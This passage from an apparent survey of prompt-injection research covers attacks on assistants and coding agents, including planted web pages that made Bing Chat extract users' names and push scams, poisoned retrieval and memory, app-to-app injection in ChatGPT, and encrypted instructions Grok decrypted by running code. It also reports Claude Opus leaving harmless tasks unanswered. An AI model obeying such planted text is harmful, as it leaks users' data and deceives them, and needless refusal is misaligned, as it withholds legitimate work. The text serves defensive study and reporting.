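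A long conversation can also help a model by giving it more evidence of what the user wants. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) used the same automated attacker to press two models for unsafe medical answers over four turns. At the first turn, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies 35% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 32% of the time. By the fourth turn, the rate had risen to 79% for GPT-4.1-mini and fallen to 4% for Claude. Claude pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth.

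## What happens when an assistant reads text planted by an outsider?

Outsiders can also reach an assistant by planting text in a web page, document or saved note that it reads for a user. Researchers demonstrated this about five months after prompt injection got its name.

### From a translation trick to planted pages

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate some English text but followed an instruction inside the text instead, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and warned that customers of products already built on GPT-3 could override the developer's instructions or get the model to print them.

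Within days, people got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The bot used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. By 16 September, Willison (2022) had admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew no reliable fix. Separating instructions from data had worked for databases, but one GPT-3 model that took them as separate inputs was still vulnerable.

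Perez and Ribeiro reported the first measurements in *Ignore Previous Prompt* (November 2022). They tried two attacks on each of 35 sample applications from OpenAI's website. Goal hijacking makes the application print a sentence the attacker chose, and prompt leaking makes it reveal the developer's instructions. Their best hijacking attempts succeeded 58.6% of the time and their best leaking attempts 23.6%.

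The strongest model was the easiest to hijack. The same attack worked 13.8% of the time on the smallest GPT-3 model, 30.5% on an earlier version of the largest and 58.6% on its newest version. A model that is better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow an attacker's, though five models are too few to establish a rule. Wording also mattered a great deal, with success at leaking ranging from 2.9% to 23.6% across three short phrasings. A low rate in a test like this may therefore only mean that the tester chose poor wording.

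In all these cases the attacker was the person typing. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that this wasn't necessary.

### The Bing Chat demonstrations

Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in web pages stored on their own computers, opened the pages in Microsoft's browser with the Bing Chat sidebar switched on, and chatted as an ordinary user would. They did not publish the pages, so nobody else's assistant could read them. To test attacks that required abilities such as sending email, they built small applications on GPT-4.

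**Data theft.** The researchers imagined a government that wanted to identify journalists or whistle-blowers. The hidden text gave Bing Chat only the goal of finding out the user's real name without raising suspicion. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then came up with its own small talk, asking about the user's plans, their job, and whether they wrote under their own name. Once it had the name, it promised access to an exclusive online community and offered a link that contained the name in disguised form.

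**Fraud.** Bing Chat told the user they had won an Amazon gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. It added that the offer would soon run out, although the planted text had not suggested any sales technique. In related tests it recommended links of the kind that spread malware, presenting them either as an urgent browser update or as further reading in a normal answer. The second approach worried the researchers more because ordinary Bing Chat answers also contained links.

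Planted text made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly and deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. When a page contained an instruction to avoid *The New York Times*, Bing Chat left the newspaper out of a news summary and told the user that it was known for misinformation. When asked for evidence, Bing Chat ran new searches and cited an article about the newspaper losing its verification badge on Twitter, which had nothing to do with accuracy. In another test, the hidden text contained a description of a politically liberal or conservative reader and an instruction to give answers that person would agree with. Bing Chat then slanted its answers on political topics that the text did not mention.

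**Persistence.** This demonstration used one of the GPT-4 test applications with a simple memory added, rather than Bing Chat. The planted text got the model to save part of the attack as a note. After the researchers reset the conversation, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the previous conversation from memory, which reactivated the attack. The only visible effect was a pirate accent, but a harmful instruction could have returned the same way. In another test application, a planted email got the model to forward the attack to everyone in the user's address book.

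Greshake and colleagues give no success rates for these attacks. They explain that a rate would depend on what users ask and on how convincing the assistant stays over several follow-up questions, and they left measuring it to later work. They do say that the attacks were easy to write and often worked on the first attempt. The demonstrations therefore show that a public product was vulnerable, but not how often an ordinary user would have been harmed.

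They also found that Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but accepted similar text from a web page. Microsoft evidently filtered the user's messages but not the web pages the assistant read.

In most cases, a planted instruction also kept working for the rest of the session, as one would expect if the page's text stayed in the context window. Greshake and colleagues suspect that the assistant's manipulated answers may also have steered its later ones. If so, removing the hostile page halfway through a conversation might not stop the attack. Microsoft's cap on session length, introduced for other reasons, at least limited how long such an instruction could last.

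### Poisoning what an assistant retrieves

Many assistants, unlike the Bing Chat sidebar, search a large collection of texts and answer from the best matches, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program called a retriever converts the question Q and each text T into lists of numbers, in such a way that related passages get similar lists. It then scores each text by

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

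where f_Q and f_T do the converting and Sim measures how close the two lists are. The k texts with the highest scores go into the model's window.

An outsider who plants a text in the collection therefore has to meet two conditions, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The text must score highly enough for the retriever to fetch it, and once the model has read it, the model must give the attacker's answer. For a single planted text,

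P(success) = P(fetched) × P(attacker's answer | fetched).

Planted text can state something false, such as the wrong name for a company's chief executive, without containing an instruction. A model that repeats the claim is answering from its sources, as its developer intended. Poisoned retrieval therefore includes attacks that are not prompt injections, and a filter that looks for commands would miss them.

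Zou and colleagues tested this with 100 short factual questions from each of three public question sets. They had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question, then added five planted texts per question to the collection. Their simulated attacker could not see the collection, the retriever or the answering model. They used Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model in the main test, and also tried an agent that could search several times before answering.

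| Question set | Texts in the collection | Correct answers with no attack | Attacker's answer, basic RAG | Attacker's answer, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 52% |

The attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, so making the collection larger gave no obvious protection. Changing the model gave no obvious protection either, as the rates ranged from 88% to 99% across the eight models in the basic test. Rewording the questions lowered the rates only to between 79% and 93%, so the attacker didn't need to guess the user's exact words.

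The automatic scoring was fairly reliable. It counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so it could include replies that mentioned the answer only to reject it. When the researchers checked the replies from five of the models by hand, their figures for this attack differed from the automatic ones by at most 5 points.

Comparisons with other kinds of planted text show that both conditions matter. These results are for Natural Questions:

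| Planted text | Its share of the five retrieved texts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles the question but offers no answer | 100% | 3% |
| A command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| Supports the false answer, with no effort to match the question | 48% | 69% |
| Meets both conditions | 96% | 97% |

The last row also shows the experiment's main weakness. The ratio of five texts among 2.7 million, about two in a million, makes the attack look easier than it is. The model read only five texts for each question, and nearly all of them came from the attacker, so it had hardly any honest text to set against the false claim. The success rate fell when the retriever fetched more than five texts. When it fetched five, the rate became very high only once more than three of them were the attacker's.

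An attacker may not need such a majority. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and reports better results than existing attacks on several question sets.

Both studies measure what happens once the text is in the collection. Zou and colleagues inserted their text directly. They argue that an outsider could do the same, citing an earlier estimate that someone could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A company's private collection would be harder to reach, though an employee might manage it.

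### Memories that outlive the conversation

A poisoned collection affects an assistant only when someone asks a matching question, and a poisoned page affects it only while the page's text is in the context window. Stored memory can spread the effect much further. Assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT now save a user's preferences, details of past projects, and standing instructions, such as a request to always reply formally (Microsoft, 2026). A false note in that memory can therefore influence a later chat unrelated to the document the note came from.

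OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to its free and main paid plans at the start of September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon found that outsiders could write to this memory, which was on by default. In *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he examined three routes: connected apps, uploaded documents or images, and web browsing.

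His examples were deliberately silly. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* describes how he got ChatGPT to remember that a user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat. According to TechSpot, OpenAI closed his report because it considered the problem a safety issue rather than a security issue.

Rehberger then built a demonstration that was harder to dismiss. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published in September 2024, he planted a memory that made ChatGPT's Mac app send an outsider everything the user typed and everything the assistant replied, including in every new chat. Closing the conversation would not have removed the spyware, though it would have ended most of the attacks on Bing Chat.

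OpenAI had fixed the Mac app the week before the post appeared. The fix stopped memories from being used to send data out, but untrusted text could still create them. Tenable, a security company that contacted OpenAI in December 2024, found another way to attack ChatGPT's memories. ChatGPT used a second model to read web pages, and that model had no access to the user's memories, presumably to contain this kind of attack. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that the second model could be made to pass instructions to the first in its output. Text in the comments under a popular article could have planted or leaked memories when a user asked for a summary. OpenAI had not deployed a solution when Tenable published its advisory.

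Rehberger planted lasting memories in Google's Gemini as well as in ChatGPT. OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that he did so in Gemini despite restrictions on which tools it could use while reading untrusted material.

### How often a planted memory works

Rehberger showed that memory attacks were possible, but like Greshake's team he was not measuring how often they worked. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, did measure this. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning, because the false memory does nothing until a later conversation calls it up. It has to pass three stages:

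P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved).

The researchers made 700 pairs, each combining a realistic document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false memory about the user. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the assistant's behaviour in conversation, such as a made-up preference for one brand. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as where to send exported files. An automated search produced the planted text, and a language model judged whether the assistant had saved the intended memory.

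For the later stages, they started new conversations without the original document and placed the false memory among genuine ones. The table shows how often each model saved the memory when it controlled its own memory tool, and how often it acted on a retrieved memory when the user raised a related subject.

| Model | Saved (behaviour) | Saved (actions) | Used once retrieved (behaviour) | Used once retrieved (actions) |
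|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Claude's advantage was mostly in the first stage, where it often refused to save a memory about actions. If such a memory was already there, Claude acted on it 60% of the time. This makes sense if the model treats a stranger's document as less reliable than its own notes, which no longer show where they came from.

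The attack rarely worked unless the later conversation was on a related subject. A separate program that chose relevant memories retrieved the false one in 90% to 98% of related conversations, but in only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Over all three stages, the attack's success rate in related conversations was 41.0% to 73.9% for behaviour, depending on the model, and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. In unrelated conversations it was never above 5%. An attacker who wants to influence a purchase therefore has to wait until the user goes shopping.

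The rates for the separate stages don't multiply exactly to these totals. For GPT-5.4 and actions, the three rates multiply to 79% (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.83), but the highest total for any model was 66.0%. The stages used different samples, so the totals are the better guide to overall risk.

Success at the first stage also depended heavily on the attacker's effort. A simpler attack from earlier work, which put the false memory in a fake user review, got GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude to save a memory about behaviour less than 5% of the time. It worked on the other three models between 62% and 79% of the time. Testing only this attack would have made the OpenAI models look almost immune.

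These rates apply to particular combinations of model and memory system, because the software around the model also affected them. When a separate program decided what to remember, the rate for behaviour fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the researchers arranged its documents and memory tool the way Claude's or Gemini's makers do.

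Pulipaka and colleagues confirmed by hand that the attack worked on real products. The ChatGPT and Claude websites each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 tries, and Kimi's did so in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so Claude's 24 of 25 is consistent with its 6.5% in the table. The results mean that an attack that works in the laboratory will probably work on the live product too.

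Companies have begun to make changes to an assistant's memory easier to trace. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described audit records that show an organisation when these changes happen. Its case study drew on reports from Rehberger and two other researchers, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror.

### When one app can influence another

Planted text can also spread within a single conversation. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists both the conversation thread and memory as places to plant it. The thread became more exposed once software from several companies could write to it.

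In October 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Apps, which lets other companies' programs run inside a chat. The catalogue grew from 122 apps in December to 888 by May 2026. A user might connect one app that books flights and another that keeps a calendar, then ask ChatGPT to add a flight to the calendar. This works because the model sees the output of both apps in one context window. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, showed in June that the same arrangement lets one app interfere with another. (This is a different Wang from the one behind *Prefill Awareness*.)

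Researchers built a hostile app that finds tourist attractions and a harmless one that books hotels. The user asked the first app for sights in Tokyo and got a genuine list, but the app also added an instruction to the conversation. When the user later asked for hotels, ChatGPT searched the hotel app for Osaka instead of Tokyo. Although the hotel app worked correctly, a user who noticed the mistake would probably have blamed it or assumed ChatGPT had made something up. In a second version, ChatGPT called the hotel app immediately, even though the user had not asked for a hotel.

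Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which a program tricks a more powerful program into doing something the first program cannot do itself. The attractions app could not operate the hotel app, but ChatGPT could operate both.

Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models tested, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking, though GPT-5.2 Thinking needed different wording. The paper reports only whether each attack succeeded, not how often, so the results can't show whether newer models resisted better. The researchers tested only their own unpublished apps. They argue that OpenAI's review would struggle to catch a hostile app, since an app can fetch its text from its own server after approval, but they did not submit one to test this.

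The researchers found two undocumented settings that made the problem worse. One gave an app's message the priority of a system instruction, and the other hid the message from the user. None of the published apps whose code they could analyse used either setting. The researchers reported both settings to OpenAI, and both still worked when the paper appeared.

Removing those settings would help, but the basic attack did not need them. It used a documented function that lets an app send the model a message, and 75 of the 888 apps used that function, for example to ask for a summary of their results. Blocking it would break those apps, and apps would still have other ways to reach the model. In tests on GPT-5.5 Thinking, an app could influence the model through the description of its tools. Instructions in an app's structured results also reached the model but did not influence it.

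Wang and colleagues blame the shared context window. A phone's operating system keeps each app's data separate and checks what passes between apps, whereas ChatGPT's window held every app's text together with no reliable record of who wrote what. They suggest giving each app its own context and having a model check whatever comes back. But that model would have to read the text to check it, so a planted instruction could influence the model too.

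### Documents that pass the attack on

Greshake and colleagues ran their email attack in a test application, but there is now a similar attack on Word, one of the world's most widely used office programs. On 28 July 2026, in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3*, Måløy reported that Copilot for Word could follow hidden instructions in a source document, alter the document it was writing, and copy the instructions into the result. Copilot could then do the same when it used the new document as a source.

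He gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has broken into. The employee asks Copilot to use it in a financial report. Copilot changes some of the company's figures and copies the hidden text into the report, which the employee shares. A colleague later uses that report as a source, and the attack continues. The original file is no longer needed, and each new document containing the hidden text comes from inside the company, so people have less reason to distrust it.

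Måløy told Microsoft on 6 March and planned to wait 90 days before publishing. After two extensions, the wait came to 144 days. Microsoft made two attempts at a fix in that time:

- **A new editing feature, on 3 April.** It stopped the original attack. On 9 April, the same day he confirmed this, Måløy got the attack working again with a different task.
- **A new model, on 14 July.** Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the still newer GPT-5.6.

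The first fix evidently dealt with one version of the attack but not the underlying weakness. Måløy gives no success rates, so the second fix may have made the attack less reliable without ending it.

The problem had not been fixed when he published. He described it in general terms but withheld the working text, reasoning that organisations could not protect themselves against a risk they had never heard of. He advises them to treat outside documents as untrusted, to check sources before giving them to Copilot, and to review the result before sharing it. These steps do not fully solve the problem, and an ordinary read-through may not reveal the hidden instructions.

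## How did the attacks change once assistants wrote code?

A coding assistant reads a programmer's files and suggests, writes or runs code. Early ones, such as GitHub Copilot, mostly finished a line or function that the programmer had begun. By 2026 companies were letting coding agents install projects, run tests and sort strangers' bug reports, often with nobody watching each step. Attackers could now present forbidden requests as code or coding tasks, and use shared code to insert text into the context window. A misled assistant could also do damage itself, whereas earlier ones could only give bad advice.

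### Requests in the form of code

Models that follow instructions well can be attacked in some of the ways that ordinary programs can. In *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, Kang and colleagues (2023) used standard attacks from computer security to make models write hate speech and scams despite the vendors' defences. They estimated that this text would probably cost less to produce than the same text written by people alone, which gives criminals a financial reason to use these attacks.

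*CodeAttack* (2024) reports that harmful requests rewritten as code-completion tasks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-4, Claude 2 and the Llama 2 models, all of which had been through safety training.

The researchers hypothesize that training on code had taught the models to put finishing the code ahead of avoiding harm. A simpler possibility is that safety training used mostly ordinary prose, so the models refused less reliably when requests took other forms. Wei and colleagues' results on forged histories fit this simpler explanation, since disguised wording alone defeated GPT-3.5. Code may be just one of several forms that safety training covered poorly. If so, adding code examples should help, but other unfamiliar forms would remain uncovered.

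Such training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, because security staff write code that resembles an attack as part of their job. CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that Bhatt and colleagues released in 2024, therefore also measured how often a model declines harmless security requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious-code requests, notes that later collections adopted the idea.

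The earlier attacks are all jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Once assistants began to choose their own context, the programmer using one could become the victim.

### How a coding assistant fills its window

Programmers rarely paste in all the code that an assistant needs, so the assistant collects it. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*, point out that completion tools combine several sources of information into one input, which creates security problems that a general-purpose chat model does not have. Suppose a programmer stops typing halfway through a function. A typical assistant then does the following:

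1. It takes the code around the cursor.
2. It looks for related code elsewhere, for example in recently opened files or in the definitions of classes and variables that the function uses.
3. It keeps only as much as the window can hold and the model can process quickly.
4. It puts the pieces into a fixed template with an instruction, such as to complete the code, and sends the result to the model as one string.

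A project's version-control system records who last changed each line of code, but assistants typically don't pass this information to the model. Code from a downloaded package can appear next to the programmer's own in the model's context, with nothing to show which is which. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven major coding assistants and found that all of them gathered context automatically and none let the programmer see, limit or log what it had gathered.

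Greshake and colleagues tested this route in 2023, in the same study as their Bing Chat demonstrations. They put an instruction inside a software package in a comment, which is a note for human readers that the computer ignores when it runs the program. When a user opened the package in an editor, Copilot's suggestions could follow the instruction until the tool dropped that code from its context window.

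The attack was possible, but it depended heavily on the surrounding code and worked much less well inside larger applications. Copilot may often have left the comment out of the context window, or other code in the window may have diluted the comment's effect. The researchers couldn't tell which, because GitHub kept its rules for choosing code secret. They said more research was needed to establish whether the attack was practical.

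They also acknowledged that anyone who imports a hostile package has already given its author a way to run code. The injection added something that only a person reading the code would find. Automated tests could not detect it because a comment does not affect how the program runs.

Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to work out how the tools choose code, and then make subtler changes that bias an assistant towards insecure suggestions. *MaPPing Your Model* (2024) makes a similar point a year later, and warns that an inattentive programmer could put the resulting flaws into a live product. It also cites evidence that capable models write insecure code with no attacker involved, so a planted flaw can pass for an ordinary mistake. Studies of people using coding assistants disagree, however, about whether the effect on security is small or large.

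### Harmless-looking edits to shared code

In *XOXO*, Štorek and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker edits shared code without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming a variable. The edit contains no instruction, but it changes the text that a language model reads, so the model may continue the code differently. A colleague reviewing the edit would see only harmless tidying.

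The researchers demonstrated this on GitHub Copilot with a small web application. Renaming one variable changed what Copilot suggested when another programmer later asked for a search feature. It had suggested safe code before the change, but now it suggested code open to SQL injection, the database attack that gave prompt injection its name. The result was consistent across sessions, partly because Copilot used very little randomness, and it persisted when the researchers moved the variable to another file. They reported the problem to GitHub and believe this particular attack no longer works.

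For the main experiment, the researchers simulated an assistant's prompt instead of testing real products. Each prompt contained a programming problem and three randomly chosen solved problems to stand in for the gathered context. They looked for harmless-looking edits that would introduce a bug or a vulnerability into the answer. A bug counted as a success if a previously correct answer then failed at least one test. A vulnerability counted only if the new code still worked but failed a security test.

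Across eight models, the average success rate was 83.67% for bugs and 52.26% for vulnerabilities. (The abstract's figure of 73.20% is the average over all three problem sets, two for bugs and one for vulnerabilities.) Results for five of the models were:

| Model | Bugs, HumanEval+ | Bugs, MBPP+ | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92% | 98% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 41% | 50% |
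| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 86% | 96% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 99.9% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 76% | 85% | 55% |

The 52.26% is the share of problems for which a patient attacker, with a copy of the victim's setup, could find an edit that worked. Neither it nor the other figures give the chance that a single renamed variable does harm, because the researchers kept trying edits on each problem until one worked or they reached a limit. Finding a bug took between 20 and 501 queries to the model on average, depending on the model and problem set, and finding a vulnerability took thousands. The rates also leave out problems that the model got wrong before any attack, and on the vulnerability test even the best model got only 52% right.

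Most attackers have little use for a random error, so the bug figures matter less than their size suggests. Vulnerabilities are more useful to attackers, and these were hard to spot. There were 17 types, and in the cases the researchers examined closely, the code worked but lacked a safety check, such as one on what a visitor had typed. Some of the bugs were subtle too, and for nearly half of the HumanEval+ problems, at least one model wrote faulty code that still passed more than 90% of the tests.

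The attacker needs commit rights (permission to change the shared code) and has to guess what a colleague will work on next. Somebody with that access could insert a vulnerability directly, but a reviewer might notice it, and the change would be recorded under the attacker's name. With XOXO, the victim's assistant writes the vulnerability instead, and the victim submits it.

Štorek and colleagues expect the attack to be stronger in real products, which gather more context, and more relevant context, than three random examples. There is some reason to doubt this, since Greshake's injections weakened as programs grew in the 2023 Copilot test. The simulated prompts also included an instruction for the model to follow the style and naming of the examples, which probably increased the examples' influence on its output. The Copilot case shows the attack can work on a real product, but it is only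 one case, in a small application.

### When the assistant can act

A bad code suggestion does nothing until a programmer accepts it, but in 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a code interpreter, which let the model write and run programs itself. The programs ran on an isolated computer that also held the user's uploaded files. Johann Rehberger found that a web page could make ChatGPT collect the contents of those files and send them to an outsider. The journalist Avram Piltch reproduced the attack for Tom's Hardware in November 2023. It worked only some of the time, and the user had to give ChatGPT the address of the hostile page.

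Around the same time, researchers found a related weakness in OpenAI's Assistants, which programmers use to build their own products. When asked to summarise a document containing a planted instruction, the model followed the instruction instead.

A user can also use an interpreter to attack the company that runs it. CyberSecEval 2 included 500 requests of this kind, 100 in each of five categories, such as breaking out of the isolated computer where the code runs or gaining extra privileges on it.

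Rehberger also found a weakness in Copilot Chat, which answers questions about code inside a programmer's editor. If a programmer asked about a file containing planted instructions, the assistant could leak information from the conversation without running a program. It could put the information in the web address of an image in its answer. When the editor automatically loaded the image, it sent that information to whoever owned the server. Rehberger told GitHub in February 2024, and GitHub had fixed the problem by the time he published in June.

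### Instructions that nobody can read until code runs

In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI showed how an assistant's ability to run code can defeat a filter. Its report, *Grok chat history leak* (2026), describes an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. The user asked Grok to summarise a web page on which the researchers had placed encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. Grok ran code to decrypt the text, followed the instructions and sent the user's data to an outside server, without the user having to click on anything. According to *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026), the data included the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history.

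A filter that checks incoming text doesn't run code, so the encrypted instructions reached it as meaningless characters. Earlier attackers had hidden instructions in simple encodings, but a model can often decode those by itself, and a filter built on a model might too. Strongly encrypted text can be recovered only by running a program. Grok could run one, so the instructions became readable only after they had passed the filter.

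Adversa also argues that the model treats the output of its own code as more trustworthy than a web page. This is plausible, but the attack may not depend on it. Ye and colleagues found that models could internally represent text from a tool as the user's words if it was written in the right style, so the model might have followed the instructions however they arrived.

Adversa told xAI about the problem on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026) gives Adversa's success rate as roughly 40% in about 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be between about 20% and 60%. Adversa sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from the publicity, but it withheld the working attack.

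The company used the same technique on Google's Gemini to get content that the model would normally refuse to produce. This is a jailbreak because the user supplies the encrypted text. The technique's success rate against Gemini had fallen sharply since June, but Google had not fully fixed the vulnerability.

Greshake and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2023. They wrote that planted instructions could be the output of a Python program that the model ran, which would let encrypted text get past safeguards. They also demonstrated a simpler version, in which Bing Chat decoded a disguised instruction by itself and followed it.

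### How vulnerable are coding agents in 2026?

CyberSecEval 2 is the best available baseline for 2024. Its prompt injections succeeded 26% to 41% of the time, depending on the model, against models including GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Code Llama. But it tested the models on their own, not agents working on a project. Results for coding agents in 2026 range from 0% to 100%, and much of that variation seems to depend on where the attacker puts the hostile material.

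Attacks succeed most often when they are placed in files that an agent is supposed to obey. Many coding assistants read a rule file, in which a team sets out how it wants code written. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes tests of poisoned rule files on 2025 versions of Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. Researchers gave the assistants ordinary tasks in five real projects and recorded the commands the assistants ran. Across 314 attacks, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%.

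Newer models are still vulnerable. Saban's *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that all 140 attempts to mislead Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 while they used a web browser failed. On a coding test, the same models followed instructions planted in a skill, a file that teaches an agent how to do a task, up to 100% of the time. Saban concludes that developers had trained the models to resist attacks mainly in browsers, where attackers had concentrated. A simpler reason may be that agents are meant to follow skills, unlike web pages. Guo and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.4 obeyed a README far more often than a code file.

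**Code that the agent runs.** An attacker can also plant a harmful program and leave the agent to run it. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, did this in 20 real projects, placing a program that stole a secret in either a test file or a configuration file. They then gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, four kinds of task, with 480 runs of each:

| Task | Secret stolen |
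|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The agent was most at risk when the user asked it to run the test file that the attacker had poisoned. A programmer who ran those tests by hand would also have run the hidden program, so the agent's mistake was more a failure to check the file first than obedience to the attacker. Running tests was also the riskiest task with GPT-5.5, a different agent program, and Anthropic's Claude Code, although attack success rates were much lower overall for Claude Code.

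Rules telling the agent to be careful made it warn the user more often but did not clearly reduce the number of thefts. These warnings often came after the program had run.

Very brief requests also lowered the success rate slightly (the odds of a theft fell by about 29%), but this effect may not occur in a wider range of projects. The paper gives two conflicting explanations. It suggests in one place that the agent did less work and so never reached the hostile code, and in another that the agent explored more thoroughly and found it.

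Agents were much better at resisting instructions placed where strangers normally write, such as comments and descriptions of proposed changes. The largest test is a public competition run by Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. In the coding scenarios, 2.51% of attempts succeeded, compared with 4.82% for agents using other tools and 3.13% for agents operating a computer screen. Across all scenarios, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

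Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on the risk from a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know this much. But the attempts include failures by beginners and early drafts by experts, and a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.51% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Attempts are not independent, but attacks on even Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted. Requiring the attack to be hidden also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, including those where the attack was not hidden.

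Not every coding task had attack success rates as low as the competition's. In the code-review part of *LongPIBench*, Liu and colleagues found that the most effective handwritten attack succeeded 86% to 94% of the time across eight models. Without any attack, the models produced the result the attacker wanted 9% to 27% of the time.

The 2.51% and the 26% to 41% of 2024 come from tests too different to show that the risk has fallen by a factor of ten or more. CyberSecEval 2 used a fixed set of 15 techniques, while the competition counted every attempt and usually required concealment. It is fairer to compare older and newer models on the same attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from all their settings, and these worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. This difference still exaggerates the improvement, because some of the attacks were in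 the set because they had worked on the older model. The newer models probably do resist a stranger's instructions better than those of 2024, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Attacks found on GitHub

Researchers or contestants wrote the attacks in all these tests. To find out what real attackers do, Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub, where programmers share code. They looked for text that the site hides from human readers but that an agent receives. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items.

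The attacks were rare but often tailored to their targets. More than half were aimed at the agents that projects use to sort reports, review changes or run automated checks, and about a fifth named the agent's actual tools or output fields. The most common goal, in 19 of the 43 attacks, was to steal passwords or other secrets. Some of the attacks may have been security research, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack has worked.

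Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 attacks to five recent models, using imitation tools so that the attacks could do no harm. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra carried out none of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out eight (19%). Luna's result may be the most relevant, because a company that wants an agent to read every new bug report has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

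Opus returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, which stopped the attack but also left the legitimate task undone. For six items, it still returned no answer after the researchers removed the hidden text.

The zeros may understate the risk, because each model gave only one response to each attack, the instructions to the agents only approximated those in real projects, and the search missed any attack written in visible text. Nakibly and Babo also cite earlier demonstrations in which comments and titles on GitHub were enough to extract passwords from agents built on Claude Code, Gemini and Copilot.

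Most of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found was benign. Two-thirds of it came from projects coordinating their own agents, for instance by leaving a note that one agent had already claimed a task. The rate of such notes grew fivefold between June and September 2026. Some record that a change has been approved, and anyone who can comment can write one. Nakibly and Babo saw no attacker copy a project's real notes, but they did not check whether the agents verify who wrote them.

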